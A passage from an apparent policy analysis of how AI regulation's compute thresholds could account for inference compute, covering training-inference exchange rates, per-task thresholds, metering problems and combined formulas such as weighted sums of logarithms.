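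The scoring also favors extra inference. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct, so their curves could not fall even if a model later replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered results on most tests.

AISI has also measured how token budgets affect the length of hacking tasks that models can do, in *More compute, more capability*. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length at which the best models succeeded 80 percent of the time rose from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14.

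A model's improvement with a larger token budget doesn't show how much training compute the extra inference can replace. As *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out, longer tasks take more compute just as they take people more time. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a job may already be able to finish it. In that case, more tokens reveal an ability the model gained in training, which matters for testing but doesn't show that a model with less training could do the same. Showing that would require comparing models with known amounts of training across the same range of token budgets.

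The available comparisons suggest that weaker agents have trouble catching up with stronger ones by taking more turns. *OpenRUA (2026)*, which tested language models as robot controllers, found that Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24 percent of attempts with a median of 301 turns, while Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 75 percent with a median of 73. Anthropic hasn't published either model's training compute, so the result doesn't show how much training compute a given amount of extra inference can replace.

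MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, requires models to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. In the original study, Epoch AI gave most attempts a budget of a billion tokens, and its current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to complete a task that would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent overall and completed only simpler programs. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 had the top score at 56 percent, and every model failed the most complex tasks despite the large budgets.

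Newer agents can keep improving their results for a long time. In *Infrathon (2026)*, agents tried to speed up the software that runs AI models, and their best score improved during the second half of the time limit in 135 of 150 runs. One long run beat several shorter ones in 9 of 12 comparisons with equal chip time. But the share of runs that improved doesn't measure the size of the improvements.

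Other studies found earlier limits. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents (2026)* found that longer interactions usually improved performance at first, but that it then levelled off or fell at a point that varied by model and subject. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains (2026)* reported that a much larger token budget barely improved one model's performance on a hacking benchmark. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI (2026)*, agents had to train other models. Extra tokens helped when the trained model faced easy tests, but on a harder test the agents mostly refined their initial strategy, although they needed a different one.

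Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between model generations. AISI says that many earlier models plateaued quickly on hacking tasks because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, it has found models that make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical tests allow. Better training therefore seems to increase how much inference a model can use, so training and inference compute are complements as well as substitutes.

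Agents can keep improving as their token budgets grow, even with diminishing returns. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes agents' overall success rates as rising linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. If going from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds 10 percentage points, the next 10 points take another 90 million tokens.

### Why the rate depends on checking

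Repeated sampling shows most clearly why the rate varies between tasks. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's success rate on a problem is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one correct answer, and 5,000 give more than 99 percent. If the success rate is zero, extra attempts achieve nothing. Even when one of the answers is correct, a person or program has to find it among thousands of wrong ones. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help when the model is usually wrong.

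Epoch AI estimated that up to six orders of magnitude of extra inference could be useful for AlphaCode when any correct program among its samples counted as a success. When the system had to choose ten programs to submit, the useful range shrank to about 1.45 orders of magnitude, which replaced one order of magnitude of training compute.

Agents that can check their work can also correct their mistakes. *Interaction Scaling (2026)* tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks, with up to 20,000 tokens for each. Reasoning alone solved at most 86.7 percent, and taking the best of several attempts also levelled off well below 100 percent. Methods that let the model revise its code after feedback solved at least 97.8 percent.

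AISI found a similar difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model resubmit answers added 25 points when the software showed the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it didn't. Users with an open question have no such software, which is one reason to be careful about applying benchmark gains to ordinary use.

How easily answers can be checked also affects which risks grow with inference compute. A program can test whether an attack on a computer system worked, and Epoch AI named hacking as one of the few important tasks where verification might be easy. Checking an answer about how to make a biological weapon could require a laboratory experiment, so thousands of attempts would presumably be less useful. On HealthBench, where models couldn't look anything up or test their advice, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens.

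The rate may also depend on the type of training. Ord later estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions this figure because it comes from a few points on charts with unnumbered compute axes, and because better algorithms can make reinforcement learning much more efficient. If Ord's estimate is even roughly right, a FLOP of reinforcement learning is much easier to replace with inference than a FLOP of pre-training, although the laws count both equally.

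Rates also go out of date. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath in April 2025. Eight months later, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score.

### What a regulator could defend

For most language tasks, a regulator could defensibly assume that 10 to 100 times more inference per task replaces a tenfold increase in training compute, and that inference beyond that replaces no more training. Ruiloba Portilla's numbers, converted to FLOP, suggest that less inference is needed, but one science test with mixed models is too little evidence for lowering the range. Where a model can check its work or divide it into easier steps, 100 to 1,000 times more inference might replace a 100-fold increase in training compute. The evidence for a 1,000-fold replacement is mostly AlphaCode and an extrapolation, so Ord's example is better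 treated as a warning than as a typical case. The HealthBench results show that some tasks warrant no allowance for extra inference.

On these assumptions, extra inference could make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with up to 10^25 on most tasks, and up to 10^26 on the tasks that suit inference best. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP needs only a twofold gain to match one at the EU threshold of 10^25. Inference is therefore most likely to let a model escape a threshold when its training compute is less than a factor of ten below it. The possible gains vary too widely to convert inference into training compute precisely, which any formula combining the two would need to do.

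The range is least reliable for long agentic tasks, where performance keeps improving at token budgets far larger than those used in the older estimates. Developers could narrow the range by testing pairs of models with the same release date and known training compute, such as the two gpt-oss models, on the same tasks at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens.

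## A threshold on compute per task

Legislators could set a separate threshold for inference compute instead of converting it into training compute. A legal duty would apply when a system can use more than a set amount of compute on one task, regardless of how little its developer used to train the model.

The argument for such a rule is that the same model can be harmless with a small compute budget and capable of dangerous work with a large one. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also compared seven models on this range and on a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59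 percent and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. Some of the extra tokens may only have let a model finish what it could already do, but that hardly matters here, because an attack that stops halfway does less damage.

The existing thresholds would not reflect the difference. For the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, 30 million tokens take 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of its training compute.

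How many tokens a task uses is only loosely related to how dangerous it is, though. AISI finds that agents need thousands of tokens for a job that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's, and this holds for ordinary software tasks as well as for hacking. A threshold of 30 million tokens would therefore also cover an agent that does a few days' work on a company's payroll software. It would miss a model that gives dangerous information it learned in training in one short answer.

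The right threshold would also keep falling as models improve. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the corporate network attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. A token budget small enough to be safe for GPT-4o may therefore be too large for Claude Opus 4.6.

### No proposal names a number

No law sets a threshold on compute per task, and no published proposal appears to name a figure for one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and the thresholds it lists apply to training, post-training or the speed of computation.

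The closest thing to a threshold on compute per task is in the technical *Appendixes* (2025) to Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human, published by the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre defines "Output Compute" as all the computation that could have affected a given output of an AI system, including the training of every model involved. For the hypothetical model, the Output Compute is 9 × 10^24 plus 2 × 10^15 FLOP for a single answer, and 9 × 10^24 plus 2 × 10^19 FLOP for 10,000 attempts at a problem. The two totals are the same to five significant figures, so a threshold on Output Compute would amount to a threshold on training compute.

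Aguirre's proposed limits are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for inference. The inference limit caps speed at about that of 100,000 H100 chips running at full capacity. An agent using 6 × 10^18 FLOP on an attack would exceed it only if it finished in less than 0.06 seconds. The cap might restrain an enormous, very fast system but would not affect a modest one that runs for a week.

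### What counts as one task

Suppose a customer asks an agent built on the hypothetical model to look for security flaws in a large program. The agent runs 50 copies of itself on different parts of the code, and each copy calls the model 200 times. In each call the model writes 500 tokens, and the tools it uses return another 500. The input to each call includes everything the copy has written and received so far.

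| What counts as the task | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One call, new text only | 1,000 | 2 × 10^14 |
| One copy's whole session, new text only | 200,000 | 4 × 10^16 |
| The whole job, new text only | 10 million | 2 × 10^18 |
| The whole job, with all the text the model rereads | 1 billion | 2 × 10^20 |

The largest figure is a million times the smallest. If a law set the threshold at 10^17 FLOP, a single call would be 500 times below it, while the job would be between 20 and 2,000 times above it. (These figures use the simple formula. With an average of 100,000 tokens in the context, the extra work of relating new text to old would add about 80 percent to the new-text figures.)

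A threshold per call would be the easiest to apply and the least useful. Software divides an agent's work into calls, and the agent's builder can make them shorter without changing what the agent achieves. Caparelli Piochi, who proposes that providers declare their largest reasoning budget per call, also points out that one agentic task can involve hundreds of calls. In the same paper, Caparelli Piochi warns that agents' combined inference compute can far exceed the model's training compute. That can be true across all users, but the job in the example takes 1/45,000 of the training compute, even with all the rereading.

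Counting compute by session has a similar weakness because it leaves out parallel copies. As AISI explains, an agent can spend the same compute on one long attempt or on many shorter ones. The o3 preview's best ARC-AGI score came from many attempts.

The most defensible unit is everything a system computes in response to one instruction from a customer, including parallel copies, subordinate agents and any models that check the answers. Researchers already count this way in experiments. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) studies systems that generate up to 48 candidate answers or revise a draft up to four times. When a system generates candidates, the token count for each question includes the candidates and the tokens a verifier uses to score them. When it revises a draft, the count includes the drafts, critiques and revisions. The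 count leaves out the small program that decides when to stop, because that program uses almost no compute.

Outside an experiment, it is harder to say where a job begins and ends. A customer may tell an agent to watch a network indefinitely, and that job will eventually pass any threshold. A customer who wants to stay below the threshold can divide one project into ten instructions. The law could add up all the compute a customer uses in a day, but then a company whose thousand employees each request a small job would look the same as a customer running one very large job.

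### Maximum, average or actual spending

A drafter also has to decide whether the threshold applies to the amount of compute a system may use on a task, the amount it usually uses, or the amount it actually used.

Actual compute use is the most direct measure, but nobody knows it until the task is over. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The heaviest run on a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the lightest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The models' predictions of their own token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the true figures and were systematically too low. *TokenCast* (2026) tries to make forecasting easier by updating the estimate while the agent works, but those updates come only after the task has begun.

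That means the compute a task actually uses can't be the trigger for anything a company must do in advance, such as testing the system or notifying a regulator. It could still trigger a pause. Keep the Future Human describes "metered inference", in which a user may run a set amount of computation and must then ask for more. The limit could be set in FLOP, tokens or time, and a person could review the job before raising the limit.

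The average is much easier to predict than a single run. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), replacing a coding agent's full specification with a plain description raised token use by 29.7 percent. Runs still varied, but predicting the distribution of costs on a new task took little effort. However, an average hides the large jobs that the threshold is meant to identify. If the hypothetical company answers a billion ordinary requests in a day and runs 100 enormous jobs of 10^21 FLOP each, those jobs raise the average by only 5 percent.

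The maximum avoids both problems. The company sets it, so it knows the figure before any job starts and can enforce it by stopping the agent. A company that permits even one job of 10^21 FLOP exceeds the threshold, however many small jobs it also runs. Keep the Future Human also uses a maximum, but for speed. Under its proposal, a developer who wanted lighter liability because its system is small would have to supply the system's maximum inference rate.

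However, a high maximum doesn't show that a system can do much with it. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, success rates rose a little from the cheapest runs to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agents spent more of their effort reopening and re-editing the same files. A company could also set its maximum just below the threshold and let customers start a new job where the last one stopped. The maximum is still the best trigger of the three, but the law would have to treat a resumed job as part of the original one.

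### Who would carry the duty

Training has one obvious responsible party, but a job often has three: the developer that trained the model, the company that built the agent, and the user who gave the instruction. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, distinguish a model, the trained network itself, from a system, which combines one or more models with other software to accomplish a task. Budgets per task apply to systems, while the thresholds in the EU and US laws apply to models.

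A developer that runs the model on its own servers has the best records. *Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all report token use for each request, with separate figures for the text the model reads and the text it writes. But the developer receives the 10,000 calls in the example as separate requests, and may not know that they belong to the same task. An agent's builder can also spread the calls across several accounts or models from several companies.

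The agent's builder knows how many copies are running, what they are working on and when they will stop. It usually sets the limit too, so it makes sense to place the duty on the builder. But there are many more agent builders than frontier developers, and some are very small. Under the EU's one-third rule, builders that don't retrain the model have no model-provider duties, so a threshold per task would create a new class of regulated companies.

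Users know the purpose of the job, which matters most for risk. But requiring them to report it would be nearly impossible to enforce against the few who want to do harm, since they would not report their jobs.

Cloud companies can't identify which customers exceed a threshold on compute per task. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they estimate each customer's total compute, which gives an upper limit for any single workload. This method suits training runs, because few customers rent enough chips to reach 10^25 FLOP. It is almost useless for single tasks. One H100 at half its peak speed performs 10^18 operations in 34 minutes, so nearly every customer who rents a chip for an afternoon could have exceeded a threshold at that level.

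### Why the operations are hard to count

The standard estimate of 2 FLOP per parameter per token was precise enough to compare inference with training. A legal threshold needs more precision, and several features of modern systems make that harder to achieve.

**Mixture-of-experts models.** A regulator who counted all of DeepSeek-R1's parameters, not just the active ones, would overstate its compute by a factor of 18. Many developers don't publish the number of active parameters. *Beyond Training* adds that none of the providers it examined shows customers which experts a request used, although in most designs the number of active parameters is enough to calculate compute.

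**Stored intermediate results.** When an agent sends the same text again with each call, the provider can store the results of processing it the first time, so that the model only has to process new text. In the example, this reduces the job from a billion tokens to 10 million. Providers don't keep the results for long, and the limit for some OpenAI models is an hour. If a copy of the agent waits two hours for a test to finish, the provider has to process the whole context again, so a slow tool raises the FLOP count.

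**Draft models.** A provider can generate text faster by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them all at once. Suppose a draft model with 5 billion parameters guesses four tokens, and the 100-billion-parameter model accepts two and adds one of its own. The large model has processed five positions to produce three tokens. Including the draft model's compute, the total is about 1.7 times the standard estimate for the same text. Ansari considered including draft-model accounting among the methods in *Beyond Training* but left it out, partly because no provider offered it.

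Providers can run a model with less precise numbers than its developer used in training. Erben and colleagues note that chips typically perform twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a regulator who estimates compute from chip time and assumes the wrong one of these formats will be wrong by a factor of two. Chip time is also a poor guide to the compute used by a single job. Providers routinely handle many customers' requests on the same hardware, and Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can currently measure utilisation separately for several processes on one chip.

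**Tool calls.** An agent may run a simulation that takes far more computation than the model used to write it. It may also query another company's closed model, and its operator often won't know how much compute the query took. Casper and colleagues observe the same problem for developers, and would accept documented estimates in an itemised account. They also recommend a separate threshold for cost, because an invoice is exact even when the compute is unknown. Prices fall so fast that a cost threshold works better for a development project than for a task. The cost of a high score on ARC-AGI dropped about 390-fold in a year.

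Counting tokens would avoid some of these problems.

| Complication | Effect of counting tokens instead |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts models | Avoids it, since parameters don't enter the count |
| Stored intermediate results | Makes it visible, since providers report stored tokens separately, but the law must say whether they count |
| Draft models | Avoids it if only the final text counts |
| Number formats | Avoids it |
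| Tool calls | Leaves it, except for other models that report their own tokens |

Another advantage of tokens is that companies already count them for billing. But a token count doesn't reflect the size of the model. A token from the 100-billion-parameter model takes 20 times as much compute as one from the 5-billion-parameter draft model. A token late in a long context also takes more compute than an early one. Companies divide text into tokens differently too, so the same page can contain more tokens for one model than for another.

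A more serious weakness, whether the threshold counts FLOP or tokens, is that heavier use by one model than another can be a sign of inefficiency. In tests by Bai and colleagues, Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 and had the lowest success rate of the eight models. A threshold on compute per task would apply to Kimi-K2 first, and a developer could escape it by making its model better.

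### Ord's objections and the two-tier alternative

Ord expects the first trouble to come from someone who greatly increases inference for a small number of important tasks, perhaps by a factor of 100,000. One ordinary answer from the hypothetical model, scaled up by that factor, would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or a billion tokens. Eight H100 chips at half their peak speed could process those tokens in about 14 hours, and the job would make up 0.01 percent of the company's daily inference.

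An average would hide a job like that, but a threshold on the maximum would cover any service that allowed it. Ord's other objection is that such a threshold depends on how people use a model. This is harder to answer, because people decide how to use a model after its release. A developer can launch a model with a limit of a million tokens and raise it to a billion six months later. An agent builder can get the same effect without asking the developer. Regulators would have to watch settings that change from week to week, whereas a training total is nearly complete when the model goes on sale.

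Ord therefore mentions an alternative in which the rules cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose developers have post-trained them to use a lot of inference. Nobody would have to measure compute per task. Developers would know before release whether the rules covered a model, and later changes to its inference budget would not affect that.

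The lower tier is attractive because it would clearly cover DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that is below every current threshold. The hundredfold gap between the tiers also matches the most training compute that extra inference is likely to replace on the tasks that suit it best. In the EU, where the main threshold is 10^25, a lower tier at 10^24 would match the factor of ten that inference ordinarily replaces.

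But Ord concedes that the second condition would make the rules more complex and "blur the clear demarcation lines" that make the present ones effective. DeepSeek's V3, for example, is an ordinary chat model, but according to Casper and colleagues DeepSeek produced it partly by distilling R1. One could argue either way about whether DeepSeek post-trained it for high inference. Repeated sampling can also improve results on checkable tasks without any special post-training, so a model that relies on it could stay outside the lower tier.

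The amount of post-training also won't reliably show whether a model can make use of more inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the additional training this requires can take very little data and compute. A regulator could instead test whether a model's scores keep rising between, say, 10,000 and a million tokens. That would be a sharper line, but it would turn part of the compute threshold into a capability test, and the developer would learn the result only after training.

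The larger drawback is that the lower tier would cover too many models. Developers now routinely train general-purpose models to reason, so the second condition would exclude fewer of them each year, and the tier would come close to a plain threshold of 10^24 FLOP. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, a training run of that size costs about $700,000, which many universities and small firms can afford. Exempting them would require a revenue or spending condition like the one in Anthropic's framework.

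Even so, the two-tier rule is a better trigger than a threshold per task. Its unclear cases concern one fact about each model, and a regulator could settle many of them with published examples. A threshold per task needs a definition of a job, a rule for resumed jobs and a way to combine records from several companies. The choice of definition alone can change the result by a factor of a million.

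### Open-weight models

The difference is greatest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers can't limit how much compute other people use on a task, or find out afterwards how much they used. If the duty begins when a system "can" use more compute than the threshold, every open-weight model, however small, exceeds it on the day of release. If only the developer's own service counts, the duty never applies to a model that its developer doesn't host. Caparelli Piochi faces the same limit and would ask the developers of open-weight models only for a statement in the model's documentation.

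The duty could fall on whoever runs the model. This would work for companies that host open models for paying customers, since they can meter tokens as the large developers do, but not for people who run models on their own chips. Keep the Future Human proposes building a permission system into the hardware of large clusters. A similar system could meter inference on these people's chips, but it would count all of a chip's work without separating one task from another.

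Ord thinks that heavy inference makes open-weight models somewhat less important overall, because users have to pay for the computation. The exception is a person who needs a strong result on only a few tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. That person can spend heavily on each task, and more models become good enough to help as spending rises. A threshold per task would target this kind of use, but it would depend on the person to report it. The lower tier in Ord's alternative would at least place duties on the developer before the parameters were public. It would still miss a base model that another developer later trained to reason, unless the law also covered that second developer, who might use very little training compute.

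## Formulas that combine training and inference compute

Ord's two-tier rule distinguishes models by whether the developer has post-trained them for heavy inference, not by how much inference they then use. A formula could include that amount in a single total to compare with the existing threshold.

Adding the two numbers doesn't work, because training the hypothetical model takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP and one of its answers takes only 2 × 10^15. One job would have to use 5 trillion tokens to bring the total to 10^25. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* explains that adding training compute to all the inference compute of a model's lifetime helps a developer decide how large a model to build, since smaller models take less compute to run. But that total doesn't measure what the model can do with one problem.

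A measure of capability has to convert inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute, because a FLOP spent on a problem during inference can improve the answer far more than a FLOP of training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, suggests this is because inference only has to improve the answer to one problem, while training has to improve the answers to all the problems a model might meet. Suppose ten times more inference is worth five times more training. Lengthening the hypothetical model's answer from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens would then take another 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP and help as much as another 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training, so each added FLOP of inference would be worth two billion FLOP of training.

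### Inference above a compute-optimal level

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes the most detailed rule. A model crosses a training threshold if its training compute, plus the additional training compute its extra inference is equivalent to, exceeds that threshold. Villalobos also co-wrote Epoch AI's study of exchange rates between training and inference compute.

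The formulas measure extra inference compute relative to the inference compute of a compute-optimal model. A developer with a fixed training budget can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. The compute-optimal choice is the one with the lowest loss, at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 25 by a later estimate. Data and parameters then grow together, so the number of parameters and the compute needed for each token both grow with the square root of training compute.

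For most tasks, Pistillo and Villalobos count two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute as equivalent to about two orders of magnitude more training compute. Adding inference compute beyond that usually stops improving performance. For mathematics and coding, they count five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute as equivalent to three to four orders of magnitude more training compute.

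Their example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, for which they put compute-optimal inference at about 10^11 FLOP per request. If the developer instead uses 10^15 FLOP per request, they count the excess as three orders of magnitude and convert it into two orders of magnitude of training compute. This brings the total to 10^26 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold.

The step from 10^11 to 10^15 is four orders of magnitude, not three. Perhaps they meant 10^14, the figure in another example a page or two earlier. The slip doesn't change the total, because they expect little gain on most tasks after the first two orders of magnitude of training.

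The rate for converting inference compute into training compute matters more. Pistillo and Villalobos apply one rate to most tasks, but the Epoch AI study gave that rate only for tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks. At the study's rate for most language tasks, extra inference would save one order of magnitude of training compute. The example would then end at 10^25 FLOP, which does not cross the EU threshold because a model has to exceed that figure.

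### A baseline for one token

The example has a bigger problem with its units. If a compute-optimal model has N parameters and 20N training tokens, then

6 × N × 20N = 10^24

and N is about 9.1 × 10^10. Such a model uses 2N, or about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP, on each token. The baseline of 10^11 is therefore roughly the compute for one token, although Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute as the amount per request. Any answer of 1,000 tokens is more than three orders of magnitude above it.

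| Length of answer | FLOP | Orders above 10^11 | Orders above a 1,000-token baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 tokens | 1.0 × 10^13 | 2.0 | None |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.8 × 10^14 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 5,500 tokens | 1.0 × 10^15 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 tokens | 1.8 × 10^15 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.8 × 10^16 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

Even at the lower end of the range, using 100 times more inference compute counts the same as using 100 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then reach 10^26 FLOP by writing a 55-token reply, or two to three sentences.

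The same thing happens at every size, because the baseline and the compute per token both grow with the square root of training compute. Any compute-optimal model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would pass the EU threshold after writing a few paragraphs. The Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP as its rule of thumb for calling a model general-purpose, so almost every general-purpose model would fall into the category meant for the most capable ones. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2024. They present the rule as a way to catch unusual amounts of inference, so they can't have wanted this result.

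### Repairing the baseline

The simplest fix is to multiply the compute per token by a standard answer length, such as 1,000 tokens, as in the last column of the table. The example request, at 10^15 FLOP, is then only 0.7 orders of magnitude above the baseline, and the model's total is between 3.1 × 10^24 and 5.5 × 10^24. This is under the EU threshold of 10^25, whereas the original calculation put the model over it. To reach the threshold, the model would need answers of 10,000 to 32,000 tokens, which is realistic for a reasoning model but unusual for an ordinary chatbot.

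A regulator would have to justify the standard length. Much of the evidence for the exchange rates comes from repeated sampling, where ten times more inference means ten times more attempts, so the natural standard is the length of one attempt without long reasoning. That length varies by task. A science question might take 500 tokens and a short program 2,000. Choosing 500 or 2,000 as the standard changes the total by a factor of 2.5 to 4 at the rates for most tasks.

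Real models are rarely compute-optimal, either. Pistillo and Villalobos accept this and call the criterion "somewhat artificial". The hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters, while a compute-optimal model with the same training compute would have about 270 billion and use 2.7 times more compute per token. If the law based the baseline on the compute-optimal size, the hypothetical model could write 2,700 tokens before any of its inference counted as extra. Ruiloba Portilla found that the ratio of models' actual size to their compute-optimal size is multiplied by about 0.58 each year, so this allowance would grow by some 70 percent a year with no change to the law.

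Calculating the baseline from the model's actual size avoids that. The number of parameters then cancels out, so apart from the extra compute needed for long contexts, the calculation is the number of tokens in the longest answer the developer allows, divided by the number in a standard answer.

The repaired rule would put DeepSeek-R1 above the EU threshold, which its training compute alone does not reach. R1 took an estimated 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train and could write up to 32,768 tokens in DeepSeek's tests, about 33 times the standard length. At the rates for most tasks, this brings its total to between 4 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. With the compute-optimal size as the baseline, the total is between 1.4 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

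### Whether developers would use the loophole

Pistillo and Villalobos have two main doubts about their rule. One is that developers may not want to replace training with inference, because it makes every answer more expensive. Suppose a developer trains a compute-optimal model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26, saving 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and makes up the difference with a thousand times more inference. A 1,000-token answer would take 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP from the larger model, but the smaller model needs 1.8 × 10^17 to match it. After about 550 million answers, the extra inference exceeds the training compute saved. A service with a billion answers a day would reach that number within a day. The extra spending would probably exceed the money saved even sooner, because chips tend to run less efficiently in inference than in training.

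So a company with a popular chatbot has little reason to avoid a threshold this way. But someone who needs only a few thousand very good answers would still benefit from the saving, and a dangerous project might need no more than that. The economics therefore make big companies less likely to use the loophole but do little to prevent the misuse that Ord worries about.

Their other doubt is about enforcement. If inference compute can replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute in mathematics and coding, a regulator has to monitor models far below the training threshold. They note that even more models lie above 10^22 FLOP than above 10^23 FLOP, and that monitoring inference for all of them would be difficult. They also warn that the exchange rates between training and inference compute come from experiments that were not designed to measure them.

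### A weighted sum of logarithms

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a more general formula, which its authors call "straightforward, albeit imperfect":

C_OOM = a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf)

C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, a and b are weights, and OOM stands for orders of magnitude. If the logarithms are base 10, multiplying training compute by ten adds a to the total, and multiplying inference compute by ten adds b. The paper gives no values for the weights, no threshold and no example.

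It doesn't formally derive the formula either, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Researchers have found that reasoning models' scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute and with the logarithm of inference compute. If the two effects add up, a model's score depends on a weighted sum of the two logarithms, so two models with the same sum should perform equally well.

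Jones provides the clearest evidence for this pattern. He trained about 200 programs to play the board game Hex and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages. On a nine-by-nine board, he varied how many positions each one searched to choose a move, from 1 to 512. The combinations of training and search that gave the same playing strength formed roughly straight lines on logarithmic axes, and ten times more training made up for about 15 times less search.

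The slope of such a line gives the ratio of the weights. Ten times more training compute adds a, and 15 times less search compute subtracts 1.18b, because the base-10 logarithm of 15 is 1.18. Playing strength stays the same, so a = 1.18b and b/a is about 0.85. The largest of these training runs used around 10^17 FLOP, a hundred million times less than the EU threshold, so there is little reason to expect this ratio to hold for language models. To find theirs, a regulator would have to test models of known training compute at several inference budgets and find the combinations that score the same.

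### From a score to a threshold

Setting a to 1 makes the formula easier to use, since the total is then in orders of magnitude of training compute. Ord's rule of thumb is a version of this, with a weight of 0.7 for inference. However, the raw sum still can't be compared with a legal threshold. For the hypothetical model and a 10,000-token answer, it is 24.95 + 0.7 × 15.3, or about 35.7, while the logarithm of the EU threshold is 25. The formula therefore needs a baseline too:

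Effective training compute = C_tr × (C_inf / C_0)^b

C_0 is the compute for an ordinary answer. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens from the same model. If the hypothetical model may use 10,000 tokens, its inference compute is ten times the baseline, so the formula multiplies its training compute by five, giving 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it may use 100,000 tokens, the multiplier is 25 and the total is 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American thresholds as well.

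A legislature could instead set a new threshold for the raw sum. A compute-optimal model trained with 10^25 FLOP that writes 1,000 tokens has a sum of 35.3. One trained with 10^24 FLOP reaches the same sum with an answer of about 85,000 tokens, but it would reach the EU threshold with 27,000 tokens under the version that uses the model's own baseline, because the smaller model uses about a third as much compute per token. The raw sum is appropriate if researchers measured the exchange rate in FLOP, and the other version if they measured it in tokens. A law would have to state which version it uses.

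### When a fixed weight is justified

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* also includes a simple model of reasoning that helps show when a fixed weight makes sense. At each step, the system has a chance r of successfully applying a skill, so its chance of doing so within t steps is 1 − (1 − r)^t, the same formula as for repeated sampling. When r is small, this chance depends almost entirely on r × t, so a system with a tenth of the success rate per step needs about ten times as many steps to do as well.

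If r grows as a fixed power of training compute, taking the logarithm of r × t gives a weighted sum like the one in the formula, with inference counted in steps. But elsewhere in the paper, success follows an S-shaped curve as a model's loss falls, so extra training changes r a lot in the steep middle of the curve and hardly at all near the flat ends. The exchange rate between training and inference therefore depends on how difficult the skill is for that model. A task that needs 50 skills in sequence also takes at least 50 steps, however well trained the model is.

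In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the combinations of training and inference compute that gave equal scores formed rough L-shapes, unlike Jones's straight lines. Near the corner of the L, more of one can replace some of the other, but along either arm, adding more of the same one barely raises the score. A weighted sum with fixed weights assumes straight lines, so it would keep counting additional inference at the same rate after it had stopped helping.

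One model also needs several weights, because the exchange rate varies between tasks. People also choose how much inference to use. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on an intuitive one. He warns that relying too heavily on such formulas could hide these differences. A regulator mainly worried about cyberattacks could justify using the rate for hacking tasks, but the total would then be a poor measure of other risks.

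### How much the result depends on the weight

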